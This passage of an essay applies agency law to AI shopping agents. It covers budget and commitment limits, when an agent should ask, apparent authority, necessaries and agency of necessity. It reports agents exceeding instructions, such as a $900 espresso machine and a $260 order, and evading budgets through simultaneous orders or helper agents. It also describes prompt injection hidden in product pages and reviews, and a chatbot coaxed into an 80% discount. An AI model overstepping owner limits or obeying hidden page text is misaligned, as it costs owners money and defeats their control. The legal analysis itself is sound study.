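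The definition of a week matters too. If the budget resets at midnight on Sunday, the agent can spend $200 at 11 p.m. and another $200 an hour later. A rolling limit, which counts spending over the previous seven days, would stop the second order.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for cryptocurrency payments that combines most of these limits. Before signing a payment, the software checks the amount, the time of day, the recipient, the payment method, the balance that would remain, and the daily, weekly and monthly budgets. The owner can also require approval of the first payment. A payment that fails any check goes to the owner for review.

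The design also deals with less obvious ways around a budget. If an agent sends two $180 orders at the same moment, both could pass a $200 limit before the system has recorded either, so Wang's software checks the budget and reserves the money in a single step. An agent could also exceed its limit by creating five helper agents with $200 each, so the software counts whatever a helper spends against its parent's budget as well.

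Another gap is that a payment needs to satisfy only one of the owner's policies. An owner who added a $1,000 emergency allowance without restricting the payee would have allowed the espresso machine purchase. Wang's system also keeps a separate budget for each digital currency, so limits worth $200 in each of three currencies allow about $600 in total. The target is to block at least 90% of unauthorized payments automatically while blocking or querying no more than 5% of legitimate ones. Wang presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, so it is not yet evidence that the limits work that well.

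### Limits on commitments

Most spending limits apply when money leaves the account, which is too late for a subscription. If the grocery agent signs up for a meal kit at $45 a week with a minimum term of 26 weeks, the order passes every limit on price and category, because the kit is food and $45 is well under $200. But the agent has taken on an obligation of $1,170. It probably had no actual authority to do so, because an instruction to buy each week's groceries doesn't imply a contract for half a year. Even so, the owner would rather have stopped the order than dispute it later.

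The limit should apply to total exposure, which is the most the principal could have to pay before being free to leave the contract. For the meal kit, that is every payment in the minimum term plus any cancellation charge. The software should count the full $1,170 against the limit on the day the agent signs. Otherwise the agent could sign ten contracts at $19 a month, fit them all into a single week's budget, and commit the principal to $2,280 over a year.

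The agent needs a separate limit on contract length, since some contracts have no maximum cost. A free trial that turns into a $30 monthly subscription costs $360 for each year that nobody notices it. A sensible instruction might let the agent accept terms of up to one month but require it to ask before accepting anything that renews automatically. Contracts that charge by usage also need a spending cap, because otherwise the principal can't know how much they could owe.

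Turning an agent off doesn't undo the commitments it has already made. In Wang's protocol, the owner can freeze an agent at any time, but the freeze does not recall payments the agent has already signed or cancel spending allowances already granted to others. An ordinary subscription also continues until somebody cancels it.

### When the agent should ask first

Limits decide what an agent must not do alone. Within them, it still has to decide when to check with the owner. One simple rule, offered here as an illustration and not as a legal test, is to ask when

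*p × L > c*

where *p* is the chance that the owner doesn't want the purchase, *L* is the loss that the owner could not recover if so, and *c* is the cost of asking, mostly the owner's time and attention. The left side is the average loss from going ahead without asking. If asking reliably prevents the loss, it is worth doing whenever it costs less than that.

Suppose there is a 3% chance that a purchase is unwanted and an interruption costs the owner $1. The agent should ask first if an unwanted purchase would lose the owner more than about $33 ($1 ÷ 0.03) after any refund. A $60 kettle that the owner can return for $8 in postage has an average loss of 24 cents, so the agent should buy it without asking. A $40 nonrefundable ticket has an average loss of $1.20, so the agent should ask. The weekly groceries can usually go through without a question, because even a poor order tends to waste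 only a few dollars' worth of food.

The threshold is very sensitive to *p*, which nobody knows exactly. It rises to $100 if *p* is 1% and falls to $10 if *p* is 10%. An agent's own estimate of *p* is least reliable when it has misunderstood an instruction, because it may still be quite confident. Measured error rates for similar purchases are a better guide.

The rule also treats each purchase separately. If the agent wrongly believes that the household has a cat, it may buy thirty $30 bags of cat food, $900 in total, without ever reaching the threshold. A cumulative limit would catch this. Averages are also a poor guide to rare, large losses. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing $9,000 is an expected loss of 90 cents, which is less than the cost of asking, but most people would want to hear about it.

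Asking works only if the owner pays attention. If the owner catches only half of the unwanted purchases, the benefit of asking is halved and the threshold doubles to about $67. Asking about every small purchase also makes the owner less likely to check a large one. Wang warns that someone who receives 50 requests in half an hour may start approving them without looking, and admits that the protocol has no defense against this yet.

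Asking about the boiler costs far more than $1, because the owner is on a plane and waiting for an answer could mean a night without heating or a flooded kitchen. An owner who anticipates this can authorize the agent to order urgent repairs from a named plumber, up to a fixed sum such as $500.

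## Apparent authority: when a merchant may rely on appearances

The grocer who filled the $260 order never saw the owner's $200 limit. The agent had no actual authority to exceed it, so the grocer can collect the full price only by relying on apparent authority. Under section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, the grocer must show that the owner's words or actions led it to reasonably believe the agent had authority to place the order.

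Apparent authority has to come from the principal, so an agent can't create it by vouching for itself. Under *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent".

Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* illustrates apparent authority with the manager of a whiskey bar who tells a distributor that she is authorized to buy new products for the bar. Her statement does not create apparent authority. If the distributor has a claim against the bar's owner, it is because the owner made her the manager, and bar managers usually buy stock. Similarly, an AI agent that writes "my user has approved this purchase" on an order gives the merchant no reason to charge the user.

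### Servants sent to the shop

William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) explains when a master owes for what his servant buys on credit. If the master always pays a tradesman in cash, he does not owe for what the servant takes on credit, because he has never asked the tradesman to trust the servant. But if he sends the servant to buy on credit, even only some of the time, he owes for everything the servant takes because, Blackstone wrote, the tradesman "cannot possibly distinguish" the master's orders from the servant's own.

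Suppose a master sends a servant to the butcher every week with five shillings. In the tenth week the servant pockets the money and takes the meat on credit. The butcher can claim only against the servant, since the master never suggested that he would pay later. If the master had already settled two bills for meat taken on credit, he would owe the butcher five shillings and so pay twice.

The servant's usual work mattered too. Paying a banker's servant counted as paying the banker. But someone who gave money to a clergyman's servant, whose job did not include receiving payments, had to pay again if the servant kept it.

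In *Boston Iron Co. v. Hale* (1836), the Superior Court of New Hampshire applied the rule to a business. Hale gave his agent, Doubleday, money to buy iron for cash, but Doubleday bought it on credit. The iron company sued Hale, who had received the iron. The company had chosen to trust Doubleday, and the court held that Hale owed it nothing because he had never let Doubleday buy on credit and had already given him the money for the iron. Hale would have been liable if he had sent Doubleday for the iron first and supplied the money a few days later, since he would then have been using credit himself.

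The court contrasted this with Wayland's Case, an older English decision. Wayland had authorized his servant to buy on credit and later gave him the money to pay, which the servant embezzled. Wayland still owed the merchant, because the debt was already his when the servant took the money.

Courts have differed on whether a single past purchase is enough to create an appearance of authority. In *Hazard v. Treadwell*, an English court held a master liable after he had paid for one earlier purchase, but the New Hampshire judges doubted that this was enough. South Carolina's Court of Appeals gave some weight to a single payment in *Chastain v. Bowman* (1833), which Wambaugh reprints in a casebook on agency. Jack, an enslaved man in charge of a river boat, agreed to carry a customer's cotton, and it burned on board. One of the boat's owners had once accepted payment for freight that his boatman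 had arranged. But the owners had also told their boatmen to take freight whenever they could, so the payment only confirmed an authority that Jack already had.

An AI agent that pays from a prepaid balance is like the servant with five shillings. Suppose it has paid a supermarket at checkout for a year, then accepts the supermarket's offer to sell it $600 of goods in four instalments. If the owner has never bought there on credit, the supermarket gives the agent credit at the supermarket's own risk. If the owner has already paid off two such plans without complaint, the supermarket can reasonably treat a third as normal. An owner who pays for an unwanted credit purchase to avoid a dispute should therefore tell the merchant not to accept another.

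### Private instructions

A servant might also have clear orders and break them. In *Fenn v. Harrison* (1790), the English judge William Ashhurst imagined a stable keeper who tells a servant to sell a horse without a warranty. The servant gives one anyway. Ashhurst thought the stable keeper would be liable on the warranty, because the public could not know about a private conversation between master and servant.

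According to *The Legal Foundations of Apparent Authority* (Barnes and Oldham, 2019), not all of Ashhurst's colleagues went so far. Justice Buller thought that a general agent, such as one who handled all of a foreign merchant's trade, could bind the principal, but that an agent appointed for one particular purpose could not bind the principal beyond it. This was hard on merchants, who often could not tell which kind of agent they were dealing with. In a 1794 case, an agent told to buy Bengal raw silk bought silk of the wrong quality, and Lord Kenyon ruled that the contract did not bind the principal.

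Lord Ellenborough, who succeeded Kenyon as chief justice in 1802, looked at such deals from the side of the person dealing with the agent. In *Pickering v. Busk* (1812), a merchant from Hull bought hemp and had it transferred into the name of Swallow, a London broker. Swallow sold it, and the owner tried to get it back. Ellenborough held that the sale was valid. "Strangers can only look to the acts of the parties", he wrote, and not to what a principal and a broker say to each other in private.

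The same reasoning applies to the $260 grocery order. Suppose the grocer has filled forty of the agent's orders, each for between $140 and $195, and the owner has paid for all of them. Households have guests and stock up before holidays, so a $260 order isn't unusual enough to make the grocer question it, and the owner owes the full amount. An order for $2,600 would be different, because a reasonable grocer would suspect a mistake.

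Whether a merchant's reliance is reasonable also depends on how hard it is to check the agent's authority. A grocer can text a customer almost for free, so a court could fairly expect it to ask about a $2,600 order. The court shouldn't expect it to ask about every $260 order, because people use agents partly to avoid such questions. The grocer also has to ask the customer directly, because an agent that answers the question is only vouching for its own authority again.

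Lawyers still disagree about why the merchant wins in these cases. Many treat apparent authority as a form of estoppel, the rule that stops people from denying something they led others to act on. Barnes and Oldham argue that apparent authority began as a true form of authority, when judges started to ask how a deal would look to a reasonable outsider.

The disagreement can affect the result. Say a merchant accepts an order at noon and the owner cancels five minutes later, before anyone has packed the goods. If apparent authority is true authority, there is already a contract and the owner has broken it. If it is estoppel, the merchant has no claim, because it lost nothing by relying on the order. Section 2.03 does not require a loss, but the Ninth Circuit's instruction does. Requiring one seems fairer for orders that software can place in a second, though many shops already let customers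 cancel before dispatch.

### A principal nobody knew about

A merchant who has never heard of the principal can't have relied on anything the principal did. An English court nevertheless held a hidden principal liable in *Watteau v. Fenwick* (1893), and lawyers have argued about the decision ever since.

Humble ran a beerhouse, the Victoria Hotel in Stockton-on-Tees. He transferred the business to a firm of brewers but stayed on as manager, with his name on the licence and over the door. The brewers allowed him to buy only bottled ales and mineral waters, but over several years he bought cigars and Bovril on credit from Watteau, who thought the business was Humble's own. When Watteau found out about the brewers, he sued them and won £22 12s. 6d.

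The brewers' barrister argued that they had never presented Humble to anyone as their agent, so Watteau had to prove that Humble really had authority. Justice Wills disagreed. He said a principal was liable for whatever an agent of that kind could usually do, and a beerhouse would usually stock cigars. Otherwise, he reasoned, any hidden principal could defeat a claim by revealing a secret limit on the agent's authority. Wills compared the brewers to a dormant partner, who has a share in a business without appearing in it and cannot rely on private limits placed on the active partner.

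The obvious objection to the judgment is that it gave Watteau, who had trusted only Humble, a second debtor he had never counted on. Rogers (2004), in *A Case harshly treated?*, reports that academics had condemned the decision for a century and that judges had mostly distinguished or ignored it, though no court had overruled it.

But the brewers are not very sympathetic, because they owned the business and chose to run it behind Humble's name. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that the law lets principals act through agents but should not let them escape the consequences of that choice. That argument would support the result. Section 2.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement also supports it, because it prevents a hidden principal from relying on instructions that give an agent less authority than a merchant would reasonably have expected if the merchant had known about the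 principal.

The rule matters more for businesses than for households. Suppose a company owns a café that trades under a different name from the company's, and uses an AI agent to order the café's supplies. The company privately forbids any order over $1,000. The agent orders $1,600 of coffee on 30-day terms from a roaster who has never heard of the company. Under section 2.06, the company would probably owe the $1,600, because a café's buyer could normally place such an order.

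It is much less clear what is "usual" for household agents. Courts once asked merchants what was usual in their trade. In a 1794 dispute over Smyrna cotton, a broker testified that he would not normally sell without his principal's consent, but admitted that the trade had no universal custom. A jury of merchants found for the agent, who had sold without asking. There is no settled custom for AI shopping agents either. Many still ask for approval before each purchase, so a merchant can't yet assume that an AI agent usually has permission to spend $900 without asking. As more owners let their agents buy without approval, that assumption will become more reasonable, even about agents whose owners never agreed to this.

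### What the merchant sees from an AI agent

Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, considers it unsettled whether a consumer creates apparent authority by setting up and using an AI agent. Part of the difficulty is that the merchant sees several technical signals but rarely hears from the owner. FBT Gibbons says these signals include a logged-in session, a payment approval and a purchase history, and points out that they prove different things. A valid card, for instance, doesn't show that the owner wanted the goods.

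A stored card is still evidence of something the owner did. In *Pickering v. Busk*, Ellenborough accepted that possession of goods would not by itself give someone authority to sell them, but the hemp's owner had gone further by putting it in the broker's name. Possession of a card number also proves little, because thieves have card numbers too. The merchant has to trace the card back to the owner's decision to give it to the agent. If the owner gave it without restrictions, the card suggests broad permission to buy.

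Many agents pay with a token, a string of data that stands in for a card number or a login. A token that works only at one supermarket, for up to $200, suggests much narrower permission than a card with a $5,000 credit line. Owners can therefore control how much authority an agent appears to have by choosing what to give it.

Past orders are better evidence because the merchant has seen the owner pay for them, but they support only similar purchases. Forty grocery orders give a supermarket good reason to accept the forty-first, but much less reason to sign the household up for a two-year phone contract.

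A provider might also tell merchants that its agents act with their owners' permission. This is weak evidence because the provider runs the agent, so its assurance is close to the agent vouching for itself. The assurance does show that the owner took the step of enrolling with the provider, but not what the owner allowed, unless the owner chose or approved the details the provider passes on.

Accepting contract terms for someone else raises the same problem. In the New Jersey Courts' *Justin Gayles et al vs Sky Zone*, a child broke a leg at a trampoline business after a third party had signed the waiver on the parent's behalf. The business wanted to send the parent's claim to arbitration, arguing that it had reasonably believed the signer had authority. The appeal court declined to accept that argument on the evidence so far. If an AI agent had accepted the waiver, the business would likewise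 need to point to something the parent did, not just to the agent's click.

Sometimes the merchant doesn't know an agent is involved. Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity, logged into its users' Amazon accounts and bought things there. In March 2026 a federal court in California ordered a preliminary halt to this, reasoning that Comet had the users' permission but not Amazon's. A merchant who thinks the customer is ordering in person has no belief about an agent's authority, so section 2.03 fits poorly. Section 2.05 may apply instead. It makes people liable if they carelessly lead a merchant to believe that a transaction is on their account and the merchant acts on that belief to its detriment, for example by shipping the goods.

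### Limits the merchant can read

A merchant who knows about a limit can't reasonably believe that the agent may exceed it. Bowstead's *A Digest of the Law of Agency* (1896) lists the English rule that an unauthorized act does not bind the principal towards people who have notice that it is unauthorized.

Automated sales make it less obvious what a merchant knows. Suppose an order for an espresso machine includes a data field marked "groceries only". No employee looks at it, and the merchant's software ships the machine. The merchant should bear the loss. A clerk who filled the order with the same note in hand would have no excuse, and a merchant shouldn't be better off for replacing the clerk with software that ignores the note. Roman law similarly rejected the excuse of customers who said they could not read the notice outside a shop.

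A small shop has a better excuse for missing the limit if it arrives in a format that hardly anyone uses yet. That excuse will weaken as formats become standard, and a merchant who has agreed to accept a format and then ignores part of it can never use it.

A merchant can't always tell whether an order breaks a limit, even when the limit is easy to read. A grocer who sees "$200 a week" can refuse an order for $260, but can't tell that a $180 order breaks the limit if the agent has already spent $150 at another shop that week. The owner should bear the loss in that case. A limit on each order, or on the type of goods, is more useful to a merchant because the order itself shows whether the agent has complied.

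Vague preferences don't limit an agent's authority. In *Whitehead v. Tuckett* (1812), a Bristol grocer had written to the brokers who sold sugar for him, asking for the best terms and for safe buyers. Ellenborough refused to treat these requests as limits on the brokers' authority, because the grocer could then have rejected any sale that turned out badly. Similarly, if an AI agent is told to "find a good price", its owner shouldn't be able to cancel a purchase merely because another shop was $40 cheaper, even if the merchant could read the instruction.

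### Dismissed agents and live credentials

An agent can keep apparent authority after the job ends. In *Summers v. Solomon* (1857), Solomon owned a jeweller's shop in Lewes that his nephew managed. The nephew regularly ordered jewellery from Summers, and Solomon paid for it. The nephew then left, ordered more jewellery from Summers in his uncle's name, and disappeared with it. Solomon had to pay, because his earlier payments had given Summers reason to trust the nephew and he had not told Summers that the nephew had gone.

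The American Law Institute adopts the same rule in section 3.11. Apparent authority can continue after actual authority ends, and lasts until the merchant can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has permission. In *Scarf v. Jardine* (1882), which Legal Guide's *Deemed Authority* quotes, Lord Blackburn stressed that the rule protects only people who "acted upon the faith that the authority continued". A jeweller who had never heard of Solomon's earlier payments could not have relied on them.

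Many husbands who separated from their wives placed newspaper notices announcing that they would no longer pay their wives' debts. Such a notice ended the wife's apparent authority for any shopkeeper who read it. A draper who had not seen the notice could still claim if the husband had regularly paid the draper's earlier bills, so a careful husband also wrote to each shop. A husband who had never paid the draper's bills did not need to advertise, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Debenham v. Mellon* (1880). A notice could not remove a husband's liability where it did not depend on appearances, such as for the necessaries of a wife he had wrongly turned out of the house.

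An owner who deletes an AI agent's app is in much the same position as Solomon. The grocer who has filled the agent's orders for a year doesn't know anything has changed. If the agent still has a working login and places an order two days later, the owner probably has to pay for it.

Cancelling the agent's card or token is more effective than a newspaper notice. The merchant's system normally checks the card at the next purchase, so a refusal warns even merchants the owner has forgotten. A merchant who gets a refusal and then charges an older card on file can hardly claim to have relied on appearances. But cancelling a card doesn't warn suppliers who sell on invoice, so a business that stops using a purchasing agent should tell them before they accept another order from the agent.

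### Manipulated and hijacked agents

Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a dispute that a small British business described online in February 2026. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the business's chatbot to offer a discount and then keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code, and the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The business cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

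Hinojosa argues that apparent authority should hold businesses to their chatbots' promises, because customers can't tell which promises a business has authorized. The argument is persuasive for a customer who asks about a discount and gets an answer, but much less so for one who spends an hour pushing the discount up to 80% and must have doubted that the business would agree to it.

Merchants can also manipulate a buyer's AI agent by hiding instructions in a web page, which agents sometimes follow. This trick is known as prompt injection. If a shop hides text on a product page telling AI agents to add a $150 extended warranty, it can't claim to have believed that the owner wanted one. But if the page openly recommends the warranty, that is ordinary sales talk of the kind shops have always used on human buyers, and an agent persuaded by it can still bind its owner.

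Suppose a stranger hides text in a customer review, and the text causes an AI agent to buy a $190 kettle instead of the $40 one its owner asked for. The shop doesn't know about the text and sees the usual agent, card and address. The owner probably has to pay, because apparent authority depends on what the merchant could see, not on why the agent went wrong. A master would likewise have had to pay if a swindler had tricked his servant into ordering the wrong goods. The shop's claim would be weaker if it had known about the hidden text and left the review up.

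If the outsider instead steals the agent's credentials and places orders with a different program, the merchant can't use section 2.03, because the owner gave that program nothing and the thief created the appearance of authority. The owner may still be liable under section 2.05 if carelessness led the merchant to believe that the order was the owner's. For example, an owner who learns on Monday that a token has leaked but leaves it active until Thursday will have trouble avoiding liability for Wednesday's orders.

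### The espresso machine

The third test purchase was a $900 espresso machine from a merchant that saw only a valid card. The owner's best argument is that storing a card for groceries gave a seller of kitchen equipment no reason to believe the agent was authorized to buy the machine. The card showed only that the bank would pay, and the merchant had no earlier orders to rely on.

The merchant has the better case, though no court has settled the question. The owner gave the agent a card with $5,000 of credit and no restriction on what it could buy. The merchant could not have discovered the grocery instruction, and a $900 espresso machine is an ordinary household purchase. The owner could have prevented it by using a card that worked only at supermarkets. So the owner probably owes the $900, under section 2.03 if the merchant knew it was dealing with an agent, or under section 2.05 if it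 thought the owner was ordering in person and has already shipped the machine. The owner can still use the shop's returns policy. Card law separately determines whether the bank must refund the payment, and it uses the term "apparent authority" in its own way.

If the order instead includes the owner's limit, "groceries only, $200 a week", in a field that the merchant has agreed to read, the merchant can't reasonably believe that the agent is authorized to buy a $900 espresso machine. The machine isn't groceries, and its price exceeds the weekly limit. If the owner sends it back, they owe nothing and the merchant must return the $900.

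## Necessaries: purchases that bind without express consent

The owner never mentioned the boiler, so the AI agent had no instruction to interpret when it paid $400 for the repair. English and American judges once faced a similar problem when a wife bought things her husband had not agreed to. They sometimes made him pay because the household needed what she had bought. The word "necessaries" refers to such purchases in three different rules.

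Under the household presumption, courts assumed that a wife who ran her husband's home had his permission to buy its necessaries on his credit. This was a guess about what he had probably agreed to, so he could disprove it.

A husband had a legal duty to support his wife. If he failed to provide for her, he had to pay the merchants who did, even if he had told them not to serve her.

Under the minors' rule, people too young to be bound by most contracts must pay a reasonable price for necessaries. The rule involves no agent, because minors pay for their own needs.

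Williston, in *The Law Of Contracts*, notes that early cases confused the husband's duty to pay for necessaries with his liability for purchases he had authorized. The difference matters because a husband could withdraw his authorization but could not cancel a duty the law imposed on him.

| Rule | Who pays | Does a private ban defeat the claim? | Does an existing supply defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
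| Household presumption | Husband | Yes, unless he had led the merchant to expect payment | Usually |
| Support duty | Husband | No | Yes |
| Minors' rule | The minor | Not relevant | Yes |

### What a husband could forbid

In *Jolly v. Rees* (1864), a husband told his wife not to buy on his credit and to ask him if she needed money. She bought clothing on credit anyway, from a tradesman who didn't know about the ban. The English Court of Common Pleas held that the husband owed nothing. Judge Byles dissented.

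The House of Lords took the majority's side in *Debenham v. Mellon* (1880). Mellon's wife ordered dresses on credit from the drapers Debenham and Freebody. According to *Interesting to Husbands*, a newspaper report of the case in the Court of Appeal, nobody argued that the dresses were extravagant, overpriced or unsuitable for her. But Mellon paid her an allowance for clothes and had forbidden her to use his credit. The drapers lost in both courts.

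Haight quotes the reasoning at length in *Wanamaker v. Weaver* (1903). In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Bramwell distinguished two meanings of "necessaries". The dresses were the kind of thing a woman in Mrs Mellon's position would need, but she did not need these particular dresses because she already had enough clothes or the money to buy them. In the House of Lords, Lord Selborne added that marriage alone gave a wife no power to bind her husband, except where he had deserted her or driven her away without support. Living together was some evidence that he had given her authority, since husbands commonly left household purchases to their wives, but a court still had to look at all the facts.

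Bramwell also said a court would infer the same authority for a sister or housekeeper who ran the home. So the household presumption came from running the home rather than from marriage, which makes it easier to apply to an AI agent that does part of that job.

A husband could be bound by his wife's purchases despite a private arrangement between them. In *Ruddock v. Marsh* (1857), a labourer's wife ordered provisions for the house on credit, although he had given her enough money to pay for them. He had to pay the merchant, who had not known about the money. The manager of a household normally orders its food, so by leaving the household to his wife, the labourer had given her apparent authority to order it. A grocer who fills the $260 order is in a similar position to that merchant, unlike a draper who sells dresses to a stranger's wife.

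### Who had to prove what

*Wanamaker v. Weaver* shows how these arguments worked at trial. Weaver lived in Rochester, New York, and earned $2,000 a year. He gave his wife $1,500 of it, in monthly payments, for the family's food and her clothes. On a trip to Philadelphia, she bought goods on his credit from John Wanamaker's store without his knowledge, and the store sued him. Weaver offered evidence that she already had plenty of similar things, and the jury found for him.

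An appeal court overturned the jury's verdict. Most of its judges thought a merchant could supply ordinary necessaries, such as clothing or towels, and charge the husband whether or not the family needed more of them. They worried merchants would otherwise have to question every married woman about what she already had at home. New York's highest court restored the verdict. Haight was not worried about such questioning, because he thought merchants were too eager to sell to risk offending their customers. He also thought husbands deserved some protection from the "seductive wiles" of tradesmen.

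The court said that if a wife had regularly bought from a shop on her husband's credit, she could keep doing so until he told the shop to stop. It said a shop that had never dealt with her should ask what authority she had.

The burden of proof shifted between the merchant and the husband. A merchant who showed that the goods suited the household benefited from the presumption. The husband could then answer it by proving that his wife already had enough, that he had given her the money or, in courts that followed *Debenham v. Mellon*, that he had forbidden the purchase. If he had warned the merchant directly, the merchant had to prove that she actually needed the goods. In *Clark v. Cox*, an 1875 case, the Michigan Supreme Court approved jury instructions that covered the presumption, the defence of an existing supply and the effect of a direct warning.

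Other American courts took the same approach. In New Jersey, Luther Martin gave his wife enough money for the family's needs and forbade her to open department store accounts, but she opened one anyway. Gummere (1913), in *James McCreery & Co. v. Martin*, held that a husband who had provided necessaries once did not have to provide them again. The Missouri Court of Appeals (1911) applied the rule to a husband who allowed credit only at a merchant he had chosen, so others could not make him pay.

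Merchants complained that it was rude to ask a customer whether her husband had agreed. Bramwell replied that this might be a good reason for not asking, but not for making the husband pay. In *Compton v. Bates*, an Illinois case, merchants took a woman's word that her husband would soon settle the bill. She was buying clothes because she planned to leave him. Pillsbury held that the merchants had sold to her at their own risk.

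### When a husband had to pay anyway

A husband who threw his wife out without money was liable for her necessaries even if he had forbidden her to use his credit. Some judges explained this by saying he had made her his agent. In *Black v. Bryan*, Hemphill quotes the English judge Alderson, who called it "a monstrous proposition" that a man who hated his wife and drove her out of doors had given her authority to make contracts for him. Alderson's colleague Martin based the husband's liability on the marriage itself.

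That is the better explanation, because the duty applied even where agency was impossible. Page, in *The Law Of Contracts*, says the husband could still owe the money if his wife was too mentally ill to act as an agent, or if the supplier did not know that she was married. But the supplier had to prove the need, as the New York Supreme Court required in *Keller v. Philips*, even though it accepted that the husband's refusal to give authority was no defence.

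A wife lost this protection if she left her husband without good cause. She also lost it if she committed adultery, even if he had already turned her out.

Necessaries included more than food and shelter. Page lists medical and dental care, a lawyer's help in some cases, and a funeral. Whether other purchases counted depended on how the couple lived. In one Massachusetts case that Williston describes, the judges refused to rule out a gold watch and a gold chain and locket as necessaries, and they allowed evidence that the husband wore diamonds and kept a fast horse.

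*Clark v. Cox* shows how uncertain this test could be. About ten weeks after her wedding, a former milliner bought some $200 of goods, mostly clothes, in her husband's name. He was in poor health and could not work. The bill was 1% of his property, worth about $20,000, but 29% of his yearly income of about $700. The shop had asked whether he could pay but not whether he had agreed. The judge, Cooley, wrote that there could be "no absolute standard of reasonable expenditure". He gave the most weight to income and some to the habits of the couple's friends. The shop lost because the wife already had what she needed.

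### A student's waistcoats

The leading case on minors is *Nash v. Inman* (1908). Nash, a London tailor, sold more than £120 worth of clothes, including eleven fancy waistcoats, to Inman, a Cambridge undergraduate who was still a minor because he was under 21. When Nash sued for the price, Inman's father testified that his son already had plenty of clothes.

The Sale of Goods Act 1893 required a minor to pay a reasonable price for necessaries, which it defined as goods suited to the minor's "condition in life" and to the minor's actual requirements at the time of sale and delivery. Nash had to prove both. The Court of Appeal held that he had failed to show that Inman needed the clothes, so he recovered nothing. As with Mrs Weaver's purchases in Philadelphia, a merchant could lose because the customer already had enough clothes.

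The minors' rule doesn't help decide whether an AI agent can bind a healthy adult, because the minor chose the goods and received them. But a similar rule applies to adults who lack the mental capacity to make a contract. Suppose an owner develops severe dementia and an AI agent keeps ordering groceries under an old instruction. The instruction may no longer give the agent authority, but the grocer could still have a claim to a reasonable price for food the owner needed and received. It would be harder to justify a claim for more than the owner needed, such as a second freezer full of meat.

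### Abolition and equality

Once married women could own property and make their own contracts, a rule that made only husbands pay was hard to defend. Some legislatures and courts abolished the rule, and others extended it to wives.

In England, Parliament abolished the wife's power to pledge her husband's credit out of necessity from August 1, 1970, as Vollans notes in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*. A court could still find that one partner had actually authorized the other to do the shopping. Four Australian jurisdictions, including New South Wales, have also abolished the wife's power, according to Thomson Reuters's *Law of Agency*, a chapter on Australian law.

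American states took different approaches to the doctrine. By the early twentieth century, a few had passed statutes that let merchants claim the price of necessaries from the wife's property too. In *Jersey Shore Medical Center v. Baum* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court made each spouse liable for the other's necessary expenses, but required creditors to seek payment first from the spouse who incurred the debt. Florida's Supreme Court abolished the doctrine in 1995 and left any new rule to the legislature. In both cases, a hospital had sued a wife for her husband's treatment. The doctrine is easier to apply to hospital bills than to dresses, because people rarely have operations on impulse.

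Germany and France have kept broader rules that treat husbands and wives alike. Section 1357 of the German Civil Code's *Book 4. Family Law* lets each spouse make contracts that provide appropriately for the family's needs, and these give both spouses rights and duties unless the circumstances indicate otherwise or the couple live apart.

In Germany, one spouse can restrict the other's power, but a family court must lift the restriction on request if there is no adequate reason for it. The restriction takes effect against merchants only under section 1412, which generally protects outsiders who did not know about it. A German husband in Mellon's position therefore could not rely solely on a private instruction to his wife.

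Article 220 of the French Civil Code lets each spouse make contracts alone for the upkeep of the household or the education of the children. Each spouse is then liable for the whole debt. This liability does not cover clearly excessive spending, which a court judges by the household's way of life, the usefulness of the purchase and whether the merchant acted in good faith.

France is stricter about credit. If only one spouse agreed to an instalment purchase or a loan, the other does not share the debt, unless the loan is a modest sum for everyday needs. In a case discussed in *Note sous Cour d'appel de Saint-Denis de La Réunion*, a company failed to make a husband pay for instalment purchases because he had not ordered or received the goods or signed a credit agreement.

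These exceptions grew over time. The 1965 text that Criminocorpus reproduces excluded only instalment purchases, and a 1985 law dealt with loans. The article now also requires courts to add several small loans together. Supporters of that change in the Assemblée nationale, the French parliament's lower house, wanted to keep one spouse from having to repay an excessive total that the other had borrowed in small amounts.

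### Emergencies

Agency of necessity began with ships, before the rules on deserted wives. A captain in a foreign port might need money for repairs and have no way to ask the ship's owner. Courts let the captain pledge the ship or sell cargo so that the voyage could continue.

In *Great Northern Railway v. Swaffield* (1874), a railway company carried a horse to a station, but nobody came to collect it. The stationmaster sent it to a nearby stable. The railway later paid the stable's charges and recovered the money from the horse's owner. Thomson Reuters lists four conditions for such a claim:

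1. The owner had entrusted property to the person who acted.
2. There was a commercial necessity for the action or expense.
3. It was impossible or extremely difficult to contact the owner.
4. The person acted in good faith and in the owner's interest.

The conditions are strict because the common law does not usually make people pay for help they did not request. If someone paints a neighbour's fence without asking, the neighbour doesn't have to pay, however good the result. In a passage that Vollans quotes, the English judge Bowen wrote that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs".

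Vollans separates two uses of the doctrine. Sometimes it binds a principal to a contract with an outsider, as when a captain sells cargo. In other cases it only lets the person who acted recover their expenses. The railway had already paid the stable, so it claimed expenses. An AI agent has no such claim, because it spends its owner's money. For the boiler repair, the doctrine would matter only if it bound the owner to a contract with the plumber.

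The first condition is doubtful because the owner entrusted the agent with a card and a grocery list, not the house. The agent's case would be stronger if it also managed the heating and was responsible for looking after the house while the owner was away.

Whether the repair was necessary depends on the damage that waiting would cause. A boiler leaking through a ceiling needs repair before the owner's six-hour flight lands. If the boiler simply stops working on a mild evening, the repair can probably wait, even if the owner would come home to no hot water.

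An agent that sends one message to a phone in airplane mode has hardly tried to reach its owner. It should also try the plane's internet service and anyone else who could decide, such as the owner's partner. Vollans argues, however, that the courts' narrow test of what counts as necessary restricts use of the doctrine more than modern communications do.

Good faith normally describes a state of mind, which is hard to apply to software. A court could ask instead whether the agent's choice served the owner. If the agent passed over a reliable plumber who charged $250 because its provider had a deal with one who charged $400, it would be hard to argue that the choice served the owner.

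The plumber can't easily check whether these conditions are met. Vollans points out that the outsider bears the risk that one was missing, yet can't tell whether the agent tried to get instructions and can't rely on the agent's word. A plumber who had to be certain before starting work would often leave the leak running, so the doctrine is least reliable when people most need a quick decision.

Some legal systems deal with emergencies by extending the authority of someone who already has a role. When a German couple own property jointly and one spouse manages it, section 1429 of the German Civil Code lets the other spouse act if illness or absence prevents the manager from acting and delay would be risky (translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice). This rule could be a useful model for an AI agent that manages a house, but it gives little support to an agent whose only job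 is to buy food.

### Purchases an AI agent could make without asking

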